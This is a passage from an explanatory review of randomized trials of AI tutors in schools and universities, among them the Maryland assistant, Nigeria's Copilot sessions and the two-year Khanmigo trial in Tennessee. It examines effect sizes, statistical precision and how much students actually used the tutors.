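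Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The abstract of the working-paper version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), gives only the 0.37 SD figure. Students with the assistant also took less part in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments (by 0.90 SD) and used the course website on fewer days (by 0.51 SD). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

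Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced activities that help students learn. A student who can get an instant answer may not reread the slides or write to the instructor. Some evidence fits this explanation. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Users were also more likely than non-users to report asking their instructor fewer questions. But students chose whether to use the assistant, so users and non-users may have differed anyway.

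The main difficulty is that few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If only users were affected, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15) and their online participation by 6 SD, neither of which is believable. University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* adds that the findings held even for students who had access but did not use the assistant, so reliance on it cannot explain those students' lower grades.

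Two kinds of explanation remain. Having the assistant may have changed what instructors did, for example by leading them to set fewer online tasks or answer fewer questions. Or the 15 instructors who received it may have differed by chance from the other 15. Chance is a strong candidate because the trial's outcomes depended partly on instructors' own practices. Some instructors grade more strictly than others, and one who sets a weekly quiz will record far more online participation than one who sets two essays.

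The method from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how large a chance difference could be. If 15% of the variation in grades lies between instructors, the standard error with 30 equal groups is about 0.15 SD, and a loss of 0.29 SD is on the edge of significance. If the share is 25%, the standard error is 0.19 SD. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of the differences between instructors, but leaves fewer instructors to compare. The displacement hypothesis is reasonable, but these results are only weak evidence for it.

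The discrepancy in participant numbers also needs explaining. EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, a description of a conference session, refers to more than 40 instructors and 3,000 students, while the paper reports 30 and 2,379. The higher figures may count everyone who signed up, and the lower ones only those who took part. But if instructors left after learning which arm they were in, the lottery would do less to keep the arms comparable.

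Rice, one of the paper's authors, told Palmer (2026) in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university is still holding back a wider release.

### When instructors design the AI themselves

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), a larger university trial published a month later, found the opposite. Instructors of applied science and maths courses proposed AI tools for their own classes, such as practice-exam generators, simulated clients for students to interview, and coaches that withheld final answers. A lottery decided whether each class got its tool immediately or at least one term later. The trial involved 55 classes and 7,200 students over three semesters.

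The main outcome was students' scores on supervised, in-person exams taken without AI. The researchers compared each class with its own results from earlier years, then compared the changes in the two arms. Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD when the researchers analysed individual students (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD when they analysed class averages (0.02 to 0.51). They found no significant change in engagement or course satisfaction.

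Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with Maryland to who designed the AI. That is possible, but Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they chose the course materials and could switch the assistant from giving direct answers to guiding students towards them. According to Bartanen, only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode on. The instructors at the 19 universities had workshops, regular video calls and a reason to make their own idea succeed, so the effect reflects both the AI and the extra thought they put into the course.

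The analysis has some weaknesses. The researchers excluded ten class-terms (one class in one term) because students could have used AI in their assessments, which was sensible but not preregistered. The main estimate also leaves out two classes that never properly introduced their AI, although including them gives similar results. The standard errors are corrected for small samples but treat the same class in different terms as separate clusters. This can be badly misleading when a class's results are related from one term to the next, as Cameron and colleagues showed with their invented policy.

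The instructors were not neutral either, since they taught the courses, supplied the data and knew when the AI was in use, and many co-wrote the paper. They had to choose their exams and other measures before the lottery, which limits how far they could favour their own tools. Exams marked by outsiders would have been a stronger safeguard.

### After-school sessions in Nigeria and a phone tutor in Ghana

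*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an after-school English programme that the World Bank ran at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. The students had volunteered and were typically 15 years old. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on GPT-4, to 657 students chosen individually by lottery. Pairs shared a computer in the school lab, and a teacher supplied the opening prompt and kept them on task without teaching the topic directly. The other 671 students had only their ordinary lessons.

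Students with a place in the programme scored 0.31 SD higher on the final test than comparison students. Part of that test covered AI and digital skills, and the comparison students had not had sessions to familiarise them with either. The effect on English alone was 0.24 SD. The most persuasive result is the effect of 0.21 SD on the regular English exam, because the schools ran it independently of the programme and it covered much more than the six weeks of sessions.

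The programme offered up to 18 extra hours of English, so the trial can't show whether Copilot did better than a teacher with a textbook would have in the same time.

Many students also missed the final test. In the programme group 64% took it, compared with 50% of the comparison group. If the extra test-takers were mostly keen students, the programme would look better than it was. De Simone and colleagues tested for this with Lee bounds, a method that discards the highest scores from the group with more test-takers until the share of students counted is the same in both groups. They report that the effects remained positive and significant.

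Matching the shares means discarding about 22% of the programme group. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 22% lowers the average by about 0.38 SD, which is more than the estimated effect. Using students' earlier results can narrow the bounds, but without that adjustment the effect could be zero. The estimate also falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD when the largest school is excluded. However, some comparison students attended the sessions, especially in the first weeks, which would have made the measured effect too small.

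The same paper briefly describes a trial in Ghana of Rori, a maths tutor that students reach through a messaging app. Students who had a phone for an hour of independent study a week improved more than students without access (effect size 0.36). The description does not give the unit of randomisation, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge. If the hour was added to ordinary lessons, the effect also includes the effect of extra study time.

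### Why the results differ

| Trial | Comparison students | Teacher's part | Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Ordinary maths lessons | Planned and led each AI lesson | Maths test by an outside firm | +0.26 |
| Maryland | Same or similar courses without the assistant | Made it available, usually in its default mode | Course grades | −0.37 in matching courses, −0.29 overall |
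| 19 universities | Same kinds of course, with AI delayed | Designed the AI | Supervised exams | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| Nigeria | No after-school sessions | Gave prompts and supervised | Test of English, AI and digital skills | +0.31 (English +0.24) |
| Ghana | No access to the tutor | Students worked independently | Maths scores | +0.36 |

The two largest gains in schools came from trials where the AI group had, or may have had, more study time. Some of the gain in Sierra Leone may also come from extra maths time. Gemini was meant to replace half of the ordinary maths lessons there, which would have kept total maths time the same, but some classes logged more than twice the requested 12 hours. Four 45-minute periods a week for eight weeks come to 24 hours, so those classes either used Gemini in nearly every lesson or had extra sessions.

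A tutor's measured effect also depends on what students would have without it. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and scores in the comparison classes hardly changed during the term, so even a moderately useful tutor could improve on ordinary lessons. Maryland's students could already use ChatGPT and similar tools, so the university's assistant was much more likely to have a small effect, in either direction, than a large one.

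In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, teachers brought students to the AI at fixed times and gave them tasks to do with it, whereas students in Maryland had to choose to open it. This difference explains why the Maryland assistant could do little good, but not why there was a loss among students who never used it.

The outside firm's test in Sierra Leone and the supervised exams at the 19 universities measure learning better than course grades, which depend on each instructor's standards and may include homework done with any chatbot. If Maryland had set a common exam, it might have found a smaller loss or none.

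The disagreement is also less sharp than the estimates suggest, because the confidence intervals for Sierra Leone and the 19 universities both come close to zero, and the Sierra Leone interval is probably too narrow. These results could all reflect a modest average benefit where teachers build the AI into their lessons, combined with an unlucky draw of instructors in Maryland. They could also reflect real differences between the programmes.

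### Developers who test their own products

Google DeepMind led the research partnership in Sierra Leone, Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation helped fund it, and a Google researcher led the writing of the report. Fab AI, which works on technology for the children who learn least, ran the evaluation, and a third organisation collected the data. An outside firm scored the tests blind, so Google had little opportunity to influence the scores. It had more influence over how much support the schools received and how the public heard about the result. The announcement emphasises the years of progress and the high use, while the result by grade is in an appendix.

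Studies involving a product's developer sometimes report unfavourable results. Maryland's researchers evaluated their own university's product and reported a loss, and their co-authors included the provost and information technology staff. The World Bank team had no product to sell but was evaluating a programme the Bank itself had run.

Further trials of Guided Learning may help settle some of these points. In India, Khawar and colleagues are testing it in science lessons for grades 6 to 8, in 240 classrooms at 16 schools with about 9,000 students. A third of the lessons are to use Gemini over 13 weeks, compared with the half planned in Sierra Leone. The researchers expect to be able to detect an effect of 0.144 SD. The formula in the previous section gives about 0.19 for the same numbers, so they are presumably counting on differences between schools and grades to explain some of the variation.

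They registered the trial in August 2026, four months after lessons with Gemini began but before the planned final test. This time they made the analysis plan public. The same teachers are again due to teach both kinds of class. In August the registry still listed the trial as ongoing, with an end date of February 2027.

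## The two-year Khanmigo trial and what its first year alone would have shown

Oreopoulos and Low believe their trial of Khanmigo is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutor in public schools. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Students in grades that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo gained slightly more in maths than students in other grades, although most seldom wrote to the tutor. Most of the gain came in the second year. If the trial had stopped after one year, it would have found no significant effect.

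### Khan Academy in remedial maths

The district gives students who are behind in maths an extra daily session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, one or two grades chosen by lottery spent these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The trial had 53 clusters, 28 in the programme and 25 outside it, and the assignments stayed the same for both years.

Khan Academy chose each student's exercises and videos based on their latest scores on MAP, a standardised maths test that students across the district take three times a year. Khanmigo, a chat window on the exercise page, offered hints and questions but not the answer.

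The comparison grades continued their usual remedial maths. In ten of the 18 schools, this combined practice software, such as Waggle or IXL, with worksheets and small-group teaching. Four schools used only software, and the other four used no software.

The original roster had 20 schools. The researchers left out the one without a working remedial programme and East Lake Academy, where staff broke the random assignment. *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*, the registered analysis plan (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), reports that East Lake added students to its Khanmigo grade partway through because a teacher thought the platform was efficient. A third school, which was about to close, stayed in the trial for the first year and then gave the programme to all its students, so the number of clusters fell to 51.

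Staff at East Lake steered students towards the programme, and staff at other schools may have done the same, but this probably does not explain the trial's result. In the first year, the Khanmigo grades had 25% to 30% more remedial students than the comparison grades. Oreopoulos and Low attribute most of this difference to the lottery, which happened to pick more of the higher grades, where more students were in remediation. When they used a statistical model to work out which East Lake students should have been in remediation and put the school back in the analysis, the estimated effect hardly changed. When they kept only the students who were already in the sample in the first term they analysed, the estimate rose by almost half.

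### Students who leave remediation

Students leave the remedial sessions once their scores are high enough. By the last term, 40% of the students in the analysis no longer attended. Excluding them because they had stopped using Khanmigo would bias the comparison. If the programme works, the students it helps most leave remediation, so those who remain are increasingly students it did not help. The comparison group, meanwhile, loses fewer of the students who improved.

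Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept every student in the analysis from their first term of remediation on, as long as they had the necessary test scores. The data support this choice. In the full sample, the Khanmigo students started each term an average of 0.044 SD behind the comparison students, which could easily be due to chance. Among students still attending, the gap was 0.088 SD and statistically significant.

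The disadvantage is that the average effect includes more and more students who no longer use the product. (The researchers' estimate for those still taking part, 0.14 SD in the second year, needs further assumptions.)

### A small average effect

Across five terms, being in a Khanmigo grade raised MAP scores by 0.040 SD per term, or 1.26 national percentile ranks. Over a whole school year, the effect was 0.062 SD (standard error 0.035). That is below the median of 0.10 SD in Kraft's survey of education trials but above his threshold for a small effect.

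The evidence that the effect is above zero is borderline. The effect per term has a p-value of 0.039 with ordinary cluster-robust standard errors and 0.051 with the wild cluster bootstrap. No single school accounts for the effect, since dropping each school in turn gives estimates between 1.06 and 1.61 percentile ranks. The annual effect is significant only at the 10% level.

The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustment for earlier scores. Without it, the effect is 0.003 SD per term, with a standard error of 0.046. Oreopoulos and Low call this estimate similar but noisier, though it is less than a tenth the size of the adjusted one. The Khanmigo students started slightly behind and finished level, so almost all of the measured gain consists of closing that gap. The adjustment is sound because earlier scores predict later ones very well.

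The last term matters a great deal too:

| Term | Guaranteed weeks of sessions | Effect (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| Spring 2025 | 7 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| Autumn 2025 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Winter 2026 | 8 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Spring 2026 | 8 | 0.074 | 0.031 |

The average of the first four terms, weighted by the number of students, is about 0.019 SD, half the five-term figure. The terms do not differ significantly from one another, so the difference between the two averages may only be due to chance, which could have raised the spring 2026 result or lowered the earlier ones.

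The timing of the analysis plan makes the spring result a little more convincing. Oreopoulos and Low dated the plan 13 May 2026, when they already had scores from four terms. They wrote that they had not compared the two arms when calculating the trial's precision, and readers have to take this on trust. But the largest effect came from the one term whose data were still arriving, so they could hardly have designed the analysis around it.

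Tennessee's annual state maths test, which the researchers registered as a joint main outcome, could help settle the matter. Khan Academy uses MAP scores to decide what each student practises, in the same four areas of maths that MAP covers, so students may have improved at that test more than at maths in general. The state test has no such link to the platform. The researchers promised in the August paper to add the state results for both years once they were final. At the end of November 2026, the Oreopoulos and Low listing on EdWorkingPapers still had the original abstract, with no state results.

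### What students wrote to Khanmigo

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched students' messages to records of their exercises. The data cover 563 students and about 100,000 exercise sessions, each lasting from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. In 56,362 of these sessions, the student made a mistake or restarted the exercise.

During the year, 96% of students sent the tutor at least one message. But the median student wrote to it on a third of the days they practised, in 14% of all sessions, and in 17% of the sessions with a mistake. When students did write after a mistake, the median conversation had three student messages.

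| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

The unrelated messages included a request for an essay on the history of pizza. The short answers may show that students were making little effort, but a question such as "What is 6 × 8?" only needs a short answer. Only one message in seven contained a question or reasoning of the student's own, which is a clearer sign of low engagement.

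Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way". The students in this trial were also behind in maths, and many may have found it hard to say what they did not understand. Stronger students might have used the tutor more.

### Why the researchers credit practice

Oreopoulos and Low think the gain came mainly from structured practice at the right level. Their best evidence is that students used the tutor little, so it had few chances to teach them.

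The paper also compares the results with earlier research on Khan Academy without AI. Each hour on the platform in the Tennessee trial produced an estimated gain of 0.0072 SD. The earlier research found an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where students turned practice time into mastered skills most efficiently. Ordinary Khan Academy practice could therefore account for the whole Tennessee gain, though the comparison doesn't prove that it did. The 95% confidence interval for the Tennessee estimate runs from about −0.001 to 0.015 SD, so an hour with Khanmigo available could have produced no gain or about three times the average gain found without AI.

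Among the Khanmigo students, those who mastered one more skill a week scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of term. Those who had one more chat a week scored 0.006 SD higher, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared students who had mastered the same number of skills. This is limited evidence against the tutor, because comparing students with equal mastery removes any benefit that comes from Khanmigo helping them past a mistake so that they master the skill. Students also chose how hard to work and how often to chat, and Oreopoulos and Low present these figures as descriptive only.

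The lottery cannot show whether the tutor itself helped, because Khanmigo grades got it together with the exercises, the matching to MAP scores and the progress reports for teachers. The researchers would have needed a third set of grades that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off to isolate the tutor's effect. Barshay (2026) writes in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the tutor "didn't add anything", which is a stronger claim than the trial's design supports. The NUMI experiment in the same district did isolate an AI tutor and found little or no benefit, but it covered only a single class period.

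### The first year on its own

Suppose that Oreopoulos and Low had ended the trial in May 2025 and published. Their estimate for the year would have been 0.020 SD with a standard error of 0.035. With 53 clusters, the t threshold is 2.01, so the 95% confidence interval is

0.020 ± 2.01 × 0.035 = −0.05 to 0.09 SD

The p-value would have been about 0.57, and the obvious headline would have been that an AI tutor made no difference. A year later, the estimate was 0.084 SD:

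| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect over the school year (SD) | 0.020 | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Standard error | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.17 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Average hours of practice | 5.7 | 10.8 | |
| Guaranteed weeks of sessions | 11 | 20 | |

The first-year interval contains the second-year estimate, so the first-year result did not rule out the effect that appeared later. It was too imprecise to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain or a small loss. Even if the true effect had been 0.084 SD from the start, a one-year trial with this precision would have had only about a 65% chance of finding it significant. With a true effect of 0.062 SD, the chance would have been about 40%.

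The first year did rule out large effects. The average effect of human tutoring, 0.3 SD, and the average for large tutoring programmes, 0.16 SD, both lie far outside the interval. A district that wanted a replacement for tutors could have concluded after one year that the programme was not one. But the first year could not show whether the programme had an effect of 0.05 SD, which might well be worth having because Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs about $15 per student per year.

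According to the analysis plan, the first year alone could reliably detect only an effect of 0.19 SD or more. The plan also included a caution against reading null results from secondary analyses as evidence of no effect. The trial was more precise than planned, probably because comparing grades within the same school removed most of the differences between schools. The actual standard error implies a smallest detectable effect of about 0.10 SD for the first year, which is still larger than either year's estimate.

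The results do not establish that the programme started working in the second year, because the difference between the years is not significant (p = 0.61 in the researchers' test, and about 0.24 if the two estimates are treated as independent). The same true effect in both years could easily have produced these results. Significant results from small trials tend to exaggerate the effect, so the figure for both years combined is a better guide than the second year alone.

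### Do schools get better at using a product?

The first year is likely to be weak because teachers have to learn the software, accounts have to work, and somebody has to find time in the week for sessions. The Hamilton County district was also switching to MAP from another test, which delayed placing students. Oreopoulos and Low left autumn 2024 out of the analysis because so few weeks of sessions remained. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan blames the first-year result on this slow start.

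The slow start could explain the difference even if no one got better at using the software. Students practised for almost twice as long in the second year. If each hour of practice had the same effect in both years, the second-year effect implies a first-year effect of 0.084 × 5.7 ÷ 10.8, or about 0.044 SD, which is well inside the first-year interval.

Students who first entered remediation in the second year provide a better test of whether schools had learned to run the programme well, because any advantage they had must have come from the schools and not from their own experience of Khan Academy. The largest such group, 750 students who joined in autumn 2025, showed no measurable gain (−0.004 SD per term, standard error 0.023). The confidence interval only just includes the trial's average of 0.040, so this result is some evidence against the idea that schools had improved.

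The usual precedent for a late effect is a trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course with textbooks and software that adapts to each student's progress. John Pane and colleagues at RAND published the results in 2014. The trial involved 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states (Israni, Sales and Pane, *Mastery Learning in Practice*, 2018). The researchers matched similar schools and randomly assigned them to the course or to their existing algebra curriculum. Each school took part for two years, with a new set of students in the second.

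*Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by the study's funder, the Institute of Education Sciences, reports no significant difference in the first year between students with and without the software. In the second year, high school students with the software scored about 0.2 SD higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not significant. Nearly all the students in the second year were new to the course, so an extra year of it cannot explain the gain. The natural explanation is that their schools had become better at teaching with the software.

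More software use does not explain the improvement, because median use fell from 33.5 hours to 23.8 in the 18 high schools whose records Israni and colleagues examined. Teachers also departed further from the standard course in the second year. Some schools asked for units in a different order to match their state's tests, and teachers more often moved students on before they had mastered a section. Israni and colleagues estimate that moving students on probably lowered those students' scores. Teachers may have fitted the software to their lessons better overall, but the records do not show which change helped, if any did.

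The late effect is also less certain than people commonly think. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), a US government review of the high school trial, gives the design its top rating but does not mark either year's result as statistically significant on its own.

A larger study of several products found no general pattern of improvement between the first and second years. The US Congress ordered a national trial of reading and maths software, which began with 16 products and 439 teachers in 132 schools (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*). Mathematica's final report covers ten products in 2005–06. Teachers' experience with the software was not systematically related to changes in its effect between the two years, and only one product had a significant positive effect. Education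 Week (2009) reports that the time students spent on the products went up and down between years, with no correlation between use and effectiveness.

A second year therefore gives schools a chance to improve but doesn't guarantee it, and what people do with the time matters more. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* describes a trial in India by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in which schools got help with setting up accounts, protecting practice time and supervising students. Use of Khan Academy rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks. With that much support, a product can show a large effect in its first year, but a school that buys it without the support may not reach the same level even in its second or third.

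Researchers sometimes change the programme between years as well. *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (2026) reports a two-year trial in Toronto that offered struggling students online tutoring at home to support their Khan Academy practice. In the first year, only 45% of the students assigned to tutoring reached a first session, so the researchers changed the offer. Any difference between the two years of such a trial reflects the new offer as well as the schools' and families' experience.

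### Novelty and new versions

A new product can also look better in its first months than it will later, because students are curious about it and teachers are paying attention. This novelty effect would inflate the results of a short trial, and researchers need a longer one to tell whether it outweighs the effect of a slow start, which would lower them.

Students' use of Khanmigo shows some signs of a novelty effect. Barshay writes that almost all of them tried it at first and largely stopped when it refused to give answers. Among students still in remediation, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, while the number of chats stayed at about 2.6 a week. A trial that measured only the first few weeks could have badly overestimated how much students would talk to the tutor over a year. The effect on test scores does not follow this pattern, because an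 effect that depended on novelty should have been largest in the first year, when everyone was new to the programme.

Long trials have the opposite problem, since the product changes while researchers are still measuring it. The version in this trial dates from 2023. On 29 January 2026, shortly before the last round of sessions, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default. The largest effect of any term followed, which might tempt a reader to credit the change. But the share of sessions in which students wrote to the tutor did not detectably change. (The records would miss a student who read a hint without replying.)

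Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor more thoroughly. Barshay reports that Khanmigo now appears automatically when a student gets a problem wrong and offers only a hint and some encouragement to a student who has not yet tried. Schools can also turn it off. The low use in Tennessee is therefore evidence about a tutor that students had to seek out, and the new version needs its own trial.

### Students who change arms

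The lottery assigned whole grades to Khanmigo or to the comparison group, and students move up a grade every year, so a sixth-grader in a Khanmigo grade could start seventh grade in a comparison grade, or the reverse. In the second year, a quarter of the comparison students had been in the programme the year before. If they kept any benefit, it raised the comparison group's results and made the second-year effect look smaller than it was.

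The movement between arms also lets researchers compare students with different histories. Oreopoulos and Low did this for 1,030 students who were in the study in both years and had the necessary scores. The table gives their progress in the second year, relative to students who were never in a Khanmigo grade:

| In a Khanmigo grade | Extra progress in the second year (SD) |
|---|---|
| First year only | 0.058 |
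| Second year only | 0.219 |
| Both years | 0.093 |

Students new to the programme gained more than twice as much as those in their second year. Novelty or diminishing returns to the same kind of practice could explain this. But students new to it in the first year gained almost nothing, as did the 750 who entered remediation in autumn 2025. The group in the table is also unusual because the strongest students had often left remediation by the second year, and it includes only 34 clusters. Oreopoulos and Low treat the comparison as exploratory, and chance may account for much of the difference.

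The analysis plan included a test of whether the effects of the two years simply add up. Under the plan, if they did not, the average effect would still be valid, but readers could not treat it as one stable effect for students with different histories. The test rejected simple addition. The main result, 0.062 SD, is therefore an average over students with quite different experiences, and it does not predict what a second year of Khanmigo adds for a student who has already had one year.

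Researchers planning a longer trial could avoid the mixing by assigning year groups. Students who began sixth grade with the tutor would keep it through eighth, and the comparison students would go without it for all three years. That would show the effect of long use directly, but a district might be unwilling to withhold the tutor for that long.

### Fade-out and what a later test would add

A gain often shrinks after a programme ends, which researchers call fade-out. Students forget some of what they learned, and comparison students may cover the same material later. Remedial teaching may also contribute, because students who catch up lose their extra sessions while those still behind keep theirs.

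The Khanmigo trial provides almost no evidence about whether learning gains fade. Students in the grades that had Khanmigo in the first year were 0.005 SD ahead when they returned in autumn 2025, with a standard error of 0.030. Their estimated first-year gain was only 0.020 SD, too small for the researchers to tell whether it lasted or vanished over the summer. According to the analysis plan, the trial could reliably detect a lasting effect only if it was at least 0.18 SD.

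Students may have lost some of each term's gain before the spring test. If students kept everything they gained, the effects for the separate terms should add up to roughly the annual effect. They add up to 0.043 SD in the first year and 0.108 SD in the second, while the annual estimates are 0.020 and 0.084 SD. This evidence is weak because the annual figures also include students who joined partway through the year, and all of these estimates are imprecise.

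Gains from human tutoring can last. Two trials of a programme run by the non-profit Saga Education in Chicago, with more than 5,000 high school students in total, found gains of 0.16 and 0.37 SD in maths that persisted into later years. But those gains were several times larger than Khanmigo's, and the students had worked closely with a person. The audit by Adak and colleagues found hardly any comparable evidence for AI tutors.

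Harm could also last, or appear late. Students in Bastani's experiment did worse on an exam after practising with unrestricted GPT-4, and the experiment did not show whether they later caught up. The MAP results are somewhat reassuring about Khanmigo, since students who depended on it should have done badly on a test without it. Slower effects are harder to rule out. Students who spent two years of remedial sessions on a screen may have had less help from a teacher who knew them, and the harm might appear only when they reach harder algebra.

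Testing students a year after they stop using the tutor would show whether they still know more than the comparison group and whether they learn new material faster or slower. In spring 2025, 482 eighth-graders in the trial finished middle school, some from Khanmigo grades and some from comparison grades. Their high school results could show whether the two groups differ later.

Such a follow-up would need to be far larger to detect a small lasting effect. If half of the second-year effect of 0.084 SD survived for a year, the remaining effect would be 0.042 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.015 instead of 0.041, and therefore about 7.5 times as many clusters, or some 380 grades. The comparison students would also have to remain without the tutor, which is becoming less likely. Khan writes that all of Khan Academy's partner districts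 will use the redesigned Khanmigo this school year.

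## How much students used the tutor, and what dosage estimates mean

The effect of an AI tutor on a school's results depends on how much students use it and how much they learn when they do. Most trials measure only the combined effect, so a small average effect like Khanmigo's could come from a weak tutor or from a good one that students rarely used. To judge which is more likely, researchers need to know the dosage, or how much of the intervention students received. There are several ways to measure dosage, and they give very different results.

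### Timetabled hours, practice and messages

Scheduled dosage is the time set aside in the timetable, delivered dosage is the time sessions actually run, and received dosage is what each student does in them. The remedial sessions in Tennessee lasted 25 to 40 minutes a day, or 125 to 200 minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low found that students in the Khanmigo grades practised on Khan Academy for an average of 30 minutes a week, or 38 minutes among those who had not yet left remediation. Even 38 minutes is less than a third of the scheduled time. Absence explains little of the gap, because attendance was 94%. Schools shortened or cancelled sessions for assemblies, tests, trips and staff absences, or used the time for something else.

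Practice time also does not measure how much students used the tutor. Students in the Khanmigo grades averaged 1.7 chats a week and sent about four messages in each. The programme was timetabled for two or three hours a week, but students practised maths for half an hour and sent the tutor about seven messages. In a typical week, about half of the students who practised did not open a chat.

In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI measured hours of Gemini use from attendance records, so each hour is one a student was present for in lessons that used Gemini, including the teacher's introduction and the class discussion. By this measure, classes averaged about 15 hours, more than the 12 requested, and 69% of students reached 12. Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages during the trial. If students sent half of them, and all 871 students in the Gemini classes worked in pairs, each pair sent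 about 130 messages, or roughly nine an hour.

Of those messages, 97.4% were on topic, and only 5% came from conversations in which students mainly wanted answers. Another Gemini model classified the messages. Teachers wrote the opening prompts, so these figures partly reflect what teachers asked for. Students used the tutor much more than Google and Fab AI had expected from earlier experience with educational technology.

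### The 5 percent problem

Low use was a problem for educational software long before language models. Laurence Holt (2024) called it the "5 percent problem" in the magazine *Education Next*. According to Oreopoulos and Low, a platform's strongest results often come from a small, self-selected group of heavy users. Barshay traces the name to a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use a product as directed, while the rest don't log in or sit idly through the session.

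Suppose a product raises scores by 0.30 SD for the 5% of students who use it as directed and does nothing for anyone else. If a district buys it for every student, the average effect is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 SD, far too small for an ordinary school trial to detect. The company could truthfully advertise a gain of 0.30 SD "for students who used it as recommended", even though 95% of the district's students gained nothing.

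### A reading tutor that many children never opened

In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tested whether human encouragement could solve this problem. They ran two randomised trials of an AI reading platform in US elementary schools and after-school programmes. Every child had access to the platform, and some, chosen by lottery, also worked with a human tutor in a small group. The tutors checked in with the children, encouraged them and dealt with technical problems, but did not teach reading.

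| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | After school, grades 1–5 | School day, grades 1–3 |
| Human tutors | Programme staff | Middle school students |
| Children in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Ever used the platform, without a human tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Average use without a human tutor | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Increase with a human tutor | 1.0 minute a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
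| Extra time over the whole trial | About 22 minutes | About 98 minutes |

According to the platform's provider, children usually need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit. The averages in the table include children who never logged in, although the paper's abstract presents them as averages for users only. In the weeks when children without a human tutor used the platform, they spent 13 minutes on it in District A and 26 in District B. These children used it in only about four weeks, on average, of trials lasting 14 to 30 weeks, so the main problem was the number of weeks with no use at all.

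Having a human tutor increased the number of stories children read each week by 71% in District A and 80% in District B, although children with a tutor had only 15 minutes per session set aside for the platform, compared with 30 for the other children. The increase in minutes of use was statistically significant at the 5% level only in District B. Reading scores did not improve in either district.

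That last result is not evidence that the AI tutor failed to teach reading, because both groups had the tutor and the trial could only measure the effect of adding a person. The difference in use was also tiny. If 30 minutes a week on the platform raised reading scores by 0.20 SD, and smaller amounts helped in proportion, the extra minute in District A would raise scores by 0.007 SD and the extra 4.4 minutes in District B by about 0.03 SD. The standard errors of the reading estimates were 0.09 and 0.14 SD, so the trials had almost no chance of detecting such gains. Carly Robinson, who led the study, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

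Use came close to the recommended level at only one school, where children with a human tutor averaged 27 minutes a week and those without one averaged 18. But only 25 children took part there, and all of them had the AI.

The study does not show why use was so low. The Overdeck Family Foundation, an American philanthropy, suggests that children may not have found the tool compelling, may have preferred to ask a teacher, or may have needed more encouragement and accountability. The schools and after-school sites may also have failed to run the sessions as planned.

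### From the offer to the effect on participants

When many students do not take part, the intent-to-treat effect understates the programme's effect on those who do. If 60 of 100 students take part and gain 5 points each, while the other 40 gain nothing, the average gain across all 100 is 3 points. Dividing 3 by 0.60, the share who took part, gives the participants' gain of 5 points.

In general, let p₁ be the share of students who take part in the group assigned to the tutor, p₀ the share in the comparison group who find their way into the programme anyway, and e the effect of taking part. If A is the average score that both groups would have had without the programme, then

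average in the assigned group = A + p₁e

average in the comparison group = A + p₀e

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (p₁ − p₀)e, which is the intent-to-treat effect. Therefore

effect on participants = intent-to-treat effect ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

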